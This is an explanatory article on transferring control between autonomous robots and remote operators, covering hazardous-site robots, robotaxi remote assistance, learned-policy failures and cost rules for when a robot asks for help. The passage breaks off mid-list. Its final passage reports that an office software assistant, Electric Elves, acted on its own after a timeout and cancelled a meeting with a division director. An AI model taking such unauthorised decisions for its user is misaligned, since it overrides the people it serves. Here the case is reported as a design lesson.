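# Handing control between autonomous robots and remote human operators in hazardous settings

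## What passes between a robot and its remote operator

A person supervises a remotely operated robot from another location and steers it when necessary. Many of these robots now run on their own much of the time. A program called the policy turns the robot's sensor readings into actions, and a human steps in when the policy runs into difficulty. A handover is any transfer of control between the policy and the human. A takeover transfers control to the human, and a return transfers it back to the policy.

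Robots of this kind work in places where people cannot safely go. On 2 October 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company began putting a robotic arm into No. 2, one of the Fukushima reactors that melted down in 2011, to cut away obstructing rails and cables and film the inside. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), the company expects the job to take about half a year. The company has so far removed about 0.9 grams of fuel debris.

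Better figures are available for an older, smaller job. In July 2001 a US Department of Energy laboratory in Idaho used a remotely driven robot to survey three rooms of a contaminated waste-treatment building. Bruemmer, Marble and colleagues, in *Intelligent Robots for Use in Hazardous DOE Environments*, compared the result with an earlier survey on foot. The workers' radiation dose fell from 82 millirem to 7, and the work took three days instead of three months. But the single robot needed six people to run it, and the radio link gave constant trouble because the thick concrete that shields against radiation also blocks radio signals. During training in a mock-up, the link dropped just after an operator had commanded the robot to accelerate, and the robot kept accelerating across the room and through the walls of the test area next door. The engineers then added a watchdog, a routine that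 halts the robot when the link fails. In the real building the robot drove out of range, stopped, and could not restore contact, so someone had to move the antenna further into the doorway.

A robot that depends wholly on its operator therefore works only as well as its communication link allows. Relying wholly on the robot's autonomous policy also causes problems. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) give three reasons why disaster and nuclear robots were still mostly under manual control at the time: collapsed or damaged buildings are too disorderly for the software, some decisions need human judgement (such as whether a victim is alive), and cautious industries do not trust autonomy. In 2011, the Fukushima plant's own workers, wearing protective suits and with only brief training, drove robots manually for hours, although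 the robots had autonomous functions.

### Forms of control

Between driving by hand and leaving the robot alone lie several intermediate arrangements. For a robot that has to reach a valve and close it, they look like this:

| Form of control | What the human sends | What the robot does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Every movement, through a joystick or similar device | Carries out the movement |
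| Shared control | Movements, continuously | Adjusts them, for example by slowing near a wall |
| Goal-setting | A destination or task, such as a click on a map | Plans the movements and makes them |
| Remote assistance | Advice or information, such as which valve is the right one | Decides what to do with it and keeps control of its movements |
| Full autonomy | Nothing after the original task | Everything |

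Goal-setting and remote assistance overlap. The distinction between advising a machine and driving it matters legally for vehicles on public roads.

Teleoperation is the oldest of these. In the 1940s and 1950s Raymond Goertz built arms that let people handle radioactive material from behind shielded walls. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, 2016) describes his first versions, controlled by rows of on–off switches, as slow and awkward because the operator could feel nothing. Goertz later linked the operator's arm and the robot's arm mechanically, so that forces travelled back to the operator's hand.

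Over longer distances, latency, the delay before a signal from one end of the link reaches the other, often determines which form is possible. Operators on the ground could feel what a German robot arm outside the International Space Station touched, because the delay was only about 20 milliseconds. With ROTEX, a robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, the round trip took six to seven seconds, too long for force feedback. The delay to the Mars rovers is several minutes, so people set goals and the rovers find their own way to them.

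The idea behind goal-setting is supervisory control, which William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced in 1967 to cope with delay. They modelled it on managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and gets summaries back. In Sheridan's definition, a human programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the loop of sensing and acting. Others soon broadened the term to cover many teleoperation systems with some automation, as Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Control/Autonomy*.

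It also matters whether the human and the machine take turns controlling the robot or control it together. Under traded control, only one of them has control at any moment. Murphy (2019), in the textbook slides *Telesystems*, describes the handover as "ok, you take it from here". Under shared control, both act on the same movement at once. In one proposed surgical system, the surgeon moves the instrument while the robot adds the motion of the beating heart, so the patient appears still to the surgeon. One journey can include both kinds of control. In the 1990s, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle steered itself for nearly all of a trip across the United States. Human and machine traded control for some stretches, such as getting on and off the interstate, and shared it on others.

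Researchers disagree on terminology. Hagenow and colleagues treat traded control as one method within the broad field of shared autonomy, whereas Chiou and colleagues reserve "shared control" for systems that mix the operator's and robot's inputs. The narrower usage suits anyone designing a handover, because a system that blends inputs continuously never hands over control. Of the 195 papers from 2020 to 2024 that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 12 used traded control and 3 dealt with emergency response. They searched for work on shared control and shared autonomy, so they will have missed studies that use other names, but research on handovers in disaster work still looks thin.

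### What a learned policy is

Engineers can write a policy by hand, as rules and calculations. A learned policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train it, people operate a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images, the joint readings and what the person did. Training then adjusts these values until the network produces similar movements from similar images. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a common design in which the network outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few movements, and the network then computes a new chunk from fresh sensor readings.

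The most capable policies for handling objects are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in ordinary words. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a report of experiments on a real robot arm, divides them into three parts. The first extracts features from the images. The second, usually built on a language model, combines those features with the instruction, and the third turns the result into control signals. In *LocoPilot* (2026), a policy of this type, trained on an operator's recordings, replaced the operator at the same interface and sent the same kinds of commands at the same rate. Switching control in mid-task is much easier to build when the motors can respond to the policy and the operator in the same way.

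These policies often fail. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 40 trained policies on 42 simulated tasks, and the best succeeded in 19.3% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, reached 22.5% by choosing every movement itself, with no fine-tuning for robots. On tasks that require precision, it succeeded in only 4% of attempts, compared with roughly 17% for the best overall trained policy. Benchmark designers pick hard tasks, so none of these figures predicts how a policy will do on one well-rehearsed job. However, gripping a slippery valve is more like the precision tasks than the ones Astra did well on.

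Failure can be hard to see because a learned policy always produces a next movement, and its basic design doesn't require a check that the last one worked. When Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated table in *LIBERO-PRO*, the arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm went through nearly the same movements as before. In a similar set of simulated tests, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models told to fetch a different object went for the original one in almost every run. The motion looks competent because it closely copies motion that was competent in other circumstances. Once off course, the arm tends to stay off course. *RobustVLA* (2025) attributes this to training recordings, which seldom show anyone recovering from a mistake.

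Agia separates erratic failures from failures of progress. In an erratic failure, successive action chunks conflict, and the robot may collide with something. In a failure of progress, the chunks are consistent, but the robot stalls or drifts without advancing the task. An operator glancing at a screen could easily mistake a failure of progress for normal work.

Success rates in the tests by Zhou and colleagues fell from above 90% to zero under some changes, such as moving an object. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites averages of about 84% and 86% for two leading models on LIBERO-Plus, so total collapse is not the rule. The two benchmarks change different things, so the gap between their results does not measure a year's progress. A run can also count as a success despite a serious mistake. In one that Higham and colleagues illustrate, the robot dropped a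 bowl, picked it up again and finished the task. A drop that hardly matters on a laboratory table would be an accident with a jar of radioactive dust.

### One handover, second by second

In one invented example, a tracked robot with one arm is inspecting a contaminated building under a learned policy and has to close a valve by turning a handwheel. The operator sits outside and is also looking after two other robots. Every message takes half a second to cross the link.

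At 0 seconds, the gripper slips on the wet valve wheel, and the wrist keeps turning without moving the wheel. Nothing looks wrong, because the arm is moving as it would if the grip had held, but the fingers may be damaging the valve.

At 8 seconds, a monitor, which is a separate program that checks the policy, detects that the wrist has turned half a circle while the wheel has not moved. If steam or poor light hid the wheel from the camera, the monitor would miss the slip. But operators learn to ignore a monitor that is too sensitive.

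The robot holds its arm still and sends a help request, a message asking a human to advise or take over, which arrives at 9 seconds. The link may be down, as it was in Idaho. The message may also be too vague to use. "Task error" gives the operator almost no information, whereas a picture of the wheel and the words "gripper slipping" would save time later. If nobody answers within, say, a minute, the robot lets go of the wheel, backs away and stops. This is its fallback state, which it enters when neither policy nor human can safely continue.

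The operator has been reading another robot's radiation figures and opens the request at 20 seconds. A busier operator might have taken several minutes. Until 45 seconds, the operator checks where the fingers are, whether the wheel is damaged, and what the arm was about to do. An operator who hasn't been watching the robot lacks situation awareness, an up-to-date grasp of what is around the robot and what is likely to happen next, and the cameras may not provide it. In Idaho, the robot's own cameras could not show the obstacles right beside its wheels. In another building there, operators saw the robot begin to tip over just as it rounded a corner out of a camera's view, though it righted itself. If the remedy is simple enough, the operator can send a piece of advice, such as "grip the spoke", and leave the policy in control.

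Here the operator decides to take over, presses a button at 45 seconds and has control at 48. During the switch, the motors may briefly receive commands from both the robot and the operator, or from neither. If the operator's hand controller and the robot's arm are in different positions, the arm lurches when they are connected. Niemeyer and colleagues list three remedies: align the two devices automatically, wait until the operator has aligned them, or connect them with a fixed offset. Some takeovers come too late whatever the equipment. Murphy gives the example of the crash of DarkStar, an uncrewed aircraft. With a seven-second satellite delay and a display unsuited to live flying, even experts could not have taken control in time.

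From second 48 to second 98, the operator opens the gripper, shifts it a few centimetres, takes hold of a spoke and closes the valve. With half a second of delay each way, the operator sees the result of each movement one second after making it and can easily overshoot. Without force feedback, the operator can also easily squeeze too hard.

By 105 seconds, the operator has checked that the wheel has turned and handed control back. The policy starts again from whatever the cameras now show. The operator has left the arm in a position that may not appear in the training recordings. The policy may go back to turning a valve that is already shut, and if the operator has switched to another robot by then, nobody will see it.

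The operator spent 36 of the 48 seconds between the slip and the takeover noticing the request and looking at the scene. Halving the latency would have saved less than one second. Work on a valve can usually wait 48 seconds, but a robot sliding towards an open stairwell has to stop itself before it asks for help, because a remote operator would respond too late.

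## Deciding what the remote operator may do and what the robot does alone

The valve robot's designers let its operator either send advice or take over. Designers of other systems leave out one of these options. They have to decide early whether the remote person drives the robot, chooses among options it offers or only answers its questions, and what the robot does if no answer comes. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks have made these choices for thousands of vehicles on public roads. In 2026, seven of them described their choices in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, who had asked how people help the vehicles remotely.

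### Driving, choosing and advising

The vehicle industry's standard definitions separate remote assistance from remote driving, in which a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Six of the seven companies limit their staff to remote assistance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's remote specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. When a driverless truck meets an unusual road closure, it requests advice from a specialist and follows it only once it finds a safe way to do so. Aurora's trucks cannot accept remote steering or braking commands, which the company argues also keeps intruders from driving them.

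Waymo described a similar arrangement for its taxis in *Advice, not control* (2026). Its staff respond when a car sends a question, rather than watching the cars, and the car can reject their answer. According to Waymo's letter, the car keeps control while it waits and resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

The "advice" that remote agents give varies widely. Some Waymo requests are only about whether a car is clean or occupied, but agents at Waymo and Zoox also suggest paths for the car to follow. Motional's cars send a proposed plan with the request, and the agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside the range that the car may choose by itself.

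The table below combines the letters with the delays that companies reported for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry.

| Company | What the remote person may do | What the vehicle does if nobody answers or the link fails | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway | None given |
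| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No procedure given, though the system blocks expired commands | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another, direct it to move or stop | Moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Brings itself to a safe state | 200 ms |
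| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, drive it as a last resort | No procedure given | None given |
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | Drives on until it finds a place to pull over | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad (medians) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Can pull over by itself | 333 ms at worst |

These are the companies' own accounts. Waymo reports that an outside certification body, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of Waymo's centres in 2025 and confirmed that its practices met the industry's guidance on remote assistance. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often people help their vehicles, so outsiders cannot judge how much the vehicles depend on that help.

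Tesla is the exception in letting remote operators drive the car, though only if everything else fails. They can also reroute it or nudge it a short way forwards or backwards. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and the car will not exceed 10 mph while the operator has control. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that direct control starts only from a standstill. The car also checks the connection and its own condition before it accepts commands. Tesla's reason for allowing direct control is that an operator can promptly move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

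Some of these rescues have ended in crashes. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three, based on filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May, a third was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when the car went onto a grassy slope and struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. A safety monitor was behind the wheel in the first two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. By November, the newsletter writer Motorhead had counted five such crashes (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026).

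Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision does not give a failure rate, because crash reports would rarely include successful interventions. All three crashes happened below the 10 mph cap, which probably limited the damage but did not prevent them. Delay is unlikely to explain the Houston crash, because a car at 2 mph travels less than half a metre in half a second. More likely, the operator could not see the stump.

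Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Because the angle is fixed, the agent doesn't have to send continuous steering corrections over the link. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey in February 2026.

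Wrong advice from a remote operator can also lead a car to act unsafely. In January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote assistance agent in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. On 6 November NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because reports of cars passing school buses had continued after a software fix (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026).

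The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the Austin case. Neither seems likely, since the agent was in Michigan, and it is Waymo's staff in the Philippines who have the slower connection and hold local licences. The case does more to undermine all seven companies' claim that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can do that only if it has its own evidence of the danger. In one of Waymo's published examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. The car in Austin had asked a human about the fact its decision depended on, and presumably had little evidence to contradict a wrong answer. Answering yes or no to that question determines what the car does next almost as directly as steering it would. A designer who allows such questions could require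 a second agent's answer, or make the car wait as long as its cameras still show anything like an extended stop arm.

### What delay does to steering and to advice

The delays that the companies disclosed run from about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way on average, with May Mobility's 500 the worst case. In that time, a vehicle at constant speed travels this far:

| One-way delay | At 2 mph | At 10 mph | At 40 mph |
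|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.09 m | 0.45 m | 1.8 m |
| 300 ms | 0.27 m | 1.3 m | 5.4 m |
| 500 ms | 0.45 m | 2.2 m | 8.9 m |

An operator who steers remotely has to wait for the picture to arrive and for the command to reach the robot, as the valve robot's operator did. Doubling the one-way figures gives a rough total, but the delays in the two directions can differ a lot. Motional's link has a round-trip delay of 380 milliseconds, most of it from sending the picture to the operator. With a delay of 500 milliseconds each way, a car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres before it responds to anything on the operator's screen, not counting the operator's reaction time.

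Delay also makes steering unstable. Steering is a continuous series of small corrections, and with a delayed picture each correction answers an error that has already changed. A simple model shows the effect. Suppose a vehicle is a distance x to one side of its intended line, and the operator moves it back at a speed proportional to the offset on the screen. If τ is the round-trip delay and k is how sharply the operator corrects, then

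dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

The vehicle returns to its line without overshooting only if kτ is at most 1/e, about 0.37, where τ is the round-trip delay and k is the correction speed per metre of error. Above that it overshoots, and once kτ exceeds π/2, about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last. With a round trip of 0.6 seconds, an operator who sees the vehicle one metre off its line can steer it back at no more than about 0.6 metres a second without overshooting. With a round trip of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 1.8 metres a second. Real operators anticipate, or make a small movement and wait to see the result, so the model is unsuitable for setting a speed limit. But it shows why a remote driver with a slow link has to correct gently, which is possible at walking pace and dangerous at 40 mph.

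A job can tolerate gentle corrections if the objects involved stay still while the operator catches up, as oranges do but traffic does not. In *TEAR*, Zhang, Liu and Li (2026) delayed an operator's commands to a simulated arm that was moving oranges onto a plate. Longer delays mainly made the successful runs slower. When they discarded commands instead of delaying them, moderate losses had little effect, but severe losses reduced the success rate.

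When the remote operator only gives advice, the acceptable delay depends on how long the advice stays true. "The road ahead is closed" may hold for hours, so a quarter-second delay on the link doesn't matter. Waymo says the average time between a car's question and the agent's answer is "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent needs to review the question and respond. The extra 100 milliseconds for a link to the Philippines is a small part of that. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has identified an equivalent limit for remote assistance. A single limit may not exist, since some advice, such as "the bus's signals are off", can become false within a second or two. A faster link would not solve that, because most of the delay is the time the agent takes to respond, so the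 vehicle has to look again before it moves. Waymo and Motional both describe vehicles making this kind of check when they act on the advice.

Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive its cars remotely, gave Markey no latency figure. Its 10 mph cap limits the effect of delay. Even at 300 milliseconds each way, the car travels less than three metres during the signal's round trip.

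### When nobody answers

An adviser's slow response is acceptable only if the robot is safe while it waits. Aurora formally requires that a specialist's failure to respond, for whatever reason, should not affect the truck's safety. The truck must therefore be able to reach a fallback state by itself. For road vehicles, this is called a minimal risk condition, meaning the least dangerous state within reach, which in some places is still dangerous.

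A car that stops in a live traffic lane may block an ambulance. It may also be hit from behind, which is why Waymo built its creeping tool. One stopped car may do little harm, but hundreds stopped by the same event can jam a city. A power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymos, according to Walford (2026) in the trade round-up *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Markey's office treats the companies' reliance on pulling over as a sign that the cars need their remote staff. The cars do need remote staff to make progress, but they need them for safety only where a car cannot get out of the way alone. A designer should find out how often that happens.

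A robot that stops in a radiation field keeps absorbing radiation. If its electronics can tolerate 500 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) and the field delivers 50 gray an hour, it is likely to fail after ten hours. A few metres away, behind a concrete wall, it might last for weeks. A failed robot can also block the route for the next one, or force a person to go in and fetch it. A robot that loses its signal, as the one in Idaho did, may do better to retrace its path to the last point with good reception than to stop, though a robot trailing a cable might get tangled if it reverses.

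Aircraft cannot stop in this sense. At best, a drone can hover until its battery runs out. The documentation for ArduPilot, a widely used free autopilot, describes a typical lost-link procedure for multirotor drones. If the autopilot receives nothing from the ground station for five seconds, the drone climbs to a preset height, flies back to its launch point, pauses overhead and lands. If it cannot determine its position accurately enough to fly home, it lands where it is. When the link comes back, the drone continues the procedure until the pilot selects another flight mode, so an intermittent connection cannot pass control back and forth. The procedure's safety depends on its settings, because a return height that clears the trees at one site may be too low for a crane at the next.

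The designer also has to decide what the robot does in the moments before it declares the link lost. The Idaho robot went through a wall because it kept carrying out its last command. In the experiments by Zhang, Liu and Li, the real arm treats a command as stale after half a second and then holds the last commanded position. This brings an arm to rest, but a vehicle that holds its last commanded speed keeps moving, so it needs a rule for slowing down.

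A fallback can also injure someone when the robot misjudges its situation. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, which triggered an automatic response to pull over out of traffic while she was still underneath. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, the taxi dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

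Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but only if nobody is under the car or in front of it, and Cruise's software set off without establishing that. A more cautious rule is to stay still after any possible contact with a person until a human has looked. A Waymo did something close to this in Santa Monica, California, after hitting a child, who reported minor injuries. According to NTSB investigators, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, which blocked the lane for a while but was safer than moving straight away.

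Yet according to Waymo's letter, the car is designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without a human's confirmation. The Santa Monica stop suggests that the software treats pedestrians differently, but Waymo does not explain in the letter how the car rules out a person underneath. Anyone who approves a fallback should ask for that explanation, because pulling over is worse than blocking the road when someone is under the car.

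### Letting the robot decide who has control

When the link between a robot and its remote operator is unreliable, the decision about who controls the robot cannot wait for a message from the operator. TEAR (Zhang, Liu and Li, October 2026) makes this decision on the robot, switching a robot arm between the remote operator and a vision-language-action model that runs locally.

TEAR receives three measurements of the link: latency, jitter (how much the latency varies) and the share of commands lost. It also receives the arm's joint positions, a record of who has control and four scores based on camera images. The scores estimate whether the task is progressing, whether the gripper is engaged with its target, whether something has gone wrong and whether the scene has stopped changing.

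The scores for progress, engagement and anomalies come from CLIP, a model that converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that match more closely when the sentence fits the picture. For each score, the researchers choose two opposed sentences in advance, for example one describing an orange on the plate and one describing it on the table. If z stands for the picture, u⁺ and u⁻ for the two sentences, and λ for a fixed scaling factor, then

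score = exp(λ z·u⁺) / [exp(λ z·u⁺) + exp(λ z·u⁻)]

A score near 1 means that the picture fits the first sentence much better than the second. It is not a probability of success. The stagnation score counts how many recent pictures are almost identical to the one before. A motionless arm may have finished or be stuck, so this score is useful only together with the progress score.

A small neural network, trained on recordings of experts switching control, reads a short history of all these inputs and estimates whether an expert would be about to switch. The network does not predict the direction of the switch, so when its estimate crosses a threshold, control passes to whichever side does not have it. A second, lower threshold and a short pause prevent rapid switching back and forth. The published rule does not separately forbid switching to the operator while the link is down, so preventing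 this depends on what the network has learned. A designer working with dangerous material would want to add an explicit ban.

The researchers tested TEAR on putting oranges on a plate in simulation and yellow toy ducks on a plate with a real arm. In both tests, the link alternated between good, poor and lost. They ran each method ten times in each setting.

| | Policy alone | Operator alone | TEAR |
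|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Success, real arm | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Control steps under teleoperation, simulation | 0% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Control steps under teleoperation, real arm | 0% | 100% | 27.4% |
| Mean time of successful runs, simulation | 33.4 s | 15.3 s | 45.2 s |
| Mean time of successful runs, real arm | 59.5 s | 28.3 s | 63.7 s |

Nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 60% to 98%, and six in ten with a rate of about 31% to 83%, so TEAR's advantage over the policy alone is plausible but not established. On the real arm, a human supervisor also made four of the 22 switches, in two of the ten runs. If both runs would have failed without the supervisor, TEAR's score on its own could be as low as seven in ten.

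TEAR reduced teleoperation time by about 40%, not by the 80% and 73% that it cut from teleoperation's share of the run, because the runs took longer. In simulation, the operator teleoperated for about 9 seconds (19.8% of 45.2 seconds), against 15.3 when the operator did everything. On the real arm, the figures are roughly 17 and 28 seconds. The operator also has to stay ready for the whole run, which lasted two to three times as long as with full teleoperation, because TEAR can pass control back at any moment. An operator with several robots could not stay ready for each of them.

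More surprisingly, the operator working alone succeeded in all ten runs, in less than half of TEAR's time. With no policy to fall back on, the real arm held its position whenever commands stopped arriving, and the operator carried on once they returned. That may be all the fallback needed for a job that can pause, when outages last several seconds. TEAR would be more useful during long outages, or where the arm cannot safely stay still, but the researchers tested neither. They also degraded only the operator's commands, while in a real building the video would usually degrade too.

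In a separate test on recordings of ten simulated runs, the network predicted six control switches and got two of the experts' seven right. The best of a set of simple rules found three, but only by predicting 28. The experts' recordings with the real arm suggest that the unsolved part is detecting when the robot's own policy is failing. Latency, jitter and lost commands, which the robot can measure directly, all rose clearly before experts gave control to the policy. None of the four visual scores changed reliably before experts took control back.

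## Working out when asking for help is worth it

TEAR learned when to switch control by copying experts, so nobody had to assign numbers to how bad a failure or an interruption would be. A designer who does assign these numbers can calculate when a robot should ask for help by comparing the expected loss of each option. An option's expected loss is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability.

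### The rule and a worked example

Suppose the valve robot has hold of the wheel, but its grip looks doubtful. If it carries on alone, it will fail with probability f, and a failure costs C, so acting alone costs f × C on average. Asking costs something even when all goes well: a for the operator's effort, and w for each of the t seconds that the robot waits. The operator may also make a mistake, with probability h, and the damage then costs C as before. The robot should ask when

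a + w × t + h × C < f × C

Suppose a broken valve means a loss of 500 units, which could be dollars or minutes of lost work as long as everything else uses the same unit. If the robot acts alone, it has a 4% chance of failure, so its expected loss is 0.04 × 500 = 20. If it asks for help, the operator's effort adds 5, a 20-second wait at 0.1 per second adds 2, and the operator's 1% chance of error adds 0.01 × 500 = 5. The total is 12, so the robot should ask. Asking remains the better choice as long as the robot's chance of failure is above 12/500, or 2.4%.

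If the operator takes 120 seconds, the penalty for asking is 5 + 12 + 5 = 22, and the robot should carry on alone. It should ask only if the operator takes less than 100 seconds. Waits lengthen when several robots need the same operator, so a robot that uses a fixed t will ask too often at busy times. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), on language models that pass cases to human experts, therefore makes the penalty for asking depend on the experts' current load.

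The same rule can be written as (f − h) × C > a + w × t. The left side is the average damage the operator prevents, and the right side is the loss from the interruption. When C is very large, that loss hardly matters, and the choice depends almost entirely on whether the operator errs less often than the robot. If they err equally often, asking is never worth it, however bad the failure would be.

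The threshold for asking depends heavily on the costs involved. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that has just failed at a task and must diagnose the cause before trying a repair. The right repair costs 1 unit, the wrong one 11 and a question 3. Their scripted human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless reply, the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis. If p is the chance that this diagnosis is right, acting costs 11 − 10p on average and asking costs 6 − 1.5p, so the robot should ask when p is below about 59%, or when its chance of being wrong is above about 41%. The valve robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above only 2.4%, because a broken valve costs a hundred times the operator's effort, whereas a wrong repair by the arm adds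 only about three times the cost of a question.

Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six openly available vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. None adjusted how often it asked to match the penalty for asking. One asked every time, whether the penalty was 1 unit or 10, and another asked in only 19–29% of cases. Their stated confidence was no help either. On failed grasps, one model's stated confidence was always 50 out of 100 and another's was always 100. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones may do better. But the rule for when to ask takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave the decision to a model when the designer can calculate it from measured success rates.

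### What a simple trigger leaves out

Many robots use a trigger instead, such as "ask if you have not moved for 12 seconds". Such a trigger responds to signs of failure (a rough stand-in for f) but ignores whether a human could help. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, measured the effect of that omission. Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor area and also checked its object detections. In one ten-minute session, the robot sent an alert when it was stuck or had stopped covering new ground. In another, a learned program chose when to send alerts, using estimates of how well the robot would do alone and how much an intervention would help.

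| | No alerts | Fixed trigger | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the fixed trigger, people received an alert about every 35 seconds, and more than half of the alerts achieved nothing. The differences in the number and success of alerts are only just statistically significant, but the difference in area explored is clearer. The value of asking also depends on who answers, so a single figure for h will be wrong for at least some operators. In simulated runs with the learned alerts, the robot covered 15 square metres in the ten seconds after an alert when the help imitated an expert's, and 12 when it imitated a novice's.

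A limit on retries is another common trigger for asking for help. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a robot practising tasks with a person available to reset the scene. Under a two-try limit, each success took 10.4 seconds of human time, compared with 2.3 in the other condition, though most of that time had causes other than the limit. The alternative rule, which compares the chance of success straight after a failure with the chance from a fresh start, is more useful to a designer. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds, and a success was worth 50 seconds of robot time. If human and robot time are equally valuable, a reset is worth requesting only if it raises the chance of success by at least about 18 percentage points. If human time is worth six times as much, no reset is worth requesting.

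### Stopping, or checking another sensor

A robot can also give up on the task and go to its fallback state. Stopping carries a loss, s, which covers the unfinished work and the dangers of standing still. The robot should choose whichever of the three options has the smallest loss. Suppose the valve robot's chance of failure rises to 15% and the operator will be busy for ten minutes. The loss is now 75 for acting alone and 5 + 60 + 5 = 70 for asking. If a crew can close the valve the next day, with a loss of 60, the robot should stop. With the original figures, it should not stop, since the loss from asking is only 12.

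Sometimes the robot can find the answer in its own sensors. In simulations by Pathak and Krishna, a simple classifier with access to the arm's force readings identified why an object had slipped from the gripper 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best classifier that used only camera images. Consulting the force data carried a penalty of 0.5 units, a sixth of the penalty for asking a question. When the penalty for a question rose to 6 units or more, consulting the force data became the best option for four of the six models. The other two gained too little from the readings to justify consulting them. A designer should therefore measure whether an extra sensor improves the policy's performance before relying on it to replace a question.

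### The time test

The expected-cost rule counts every second of waiting as equally bad, which is wrong when the robot is moving toward a hazard. At half a metre a second, a robot three metres from a stairwell reaches the edge in 6 seconds, but the valve robot's operator needed 48 seconds to take control.

The robot therefore needs to pass a separate test before it asks and keeps moving:

operator's response time + robot's stopping time < time until the hazard

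A robot that fails the test must slow down or stop before asking for help. Slowing to 5 centimetres a second would give the stairwell robot 60 seconds, which is enough for a 48-second takeover if the robot can then stop within 12 seconds.

An average response time is the wrong figure to use here. If replies take 20 seconds on average, and a pending reply is always equally likely to arrive in the next second, about one in twenty will take longer than a minute. So even the slow robot needs a point at which it stops even if no one has answered. Stopping helps only if the danger comes from the robot's own movement. If water is rising around it, the robot should retreat and ask for help on the way.

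### Planning for an answer that may not come

A robot that asks also needs to know how long to wait and what to do next. An office system called Electric Elves showed what happens without a good plan. Researchers at the University of Southern California gave each member of their group a software assistant, Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. As Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, recount, Friday at first learned from its user's past answers when to decide and when to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. Four errors followed:

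- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
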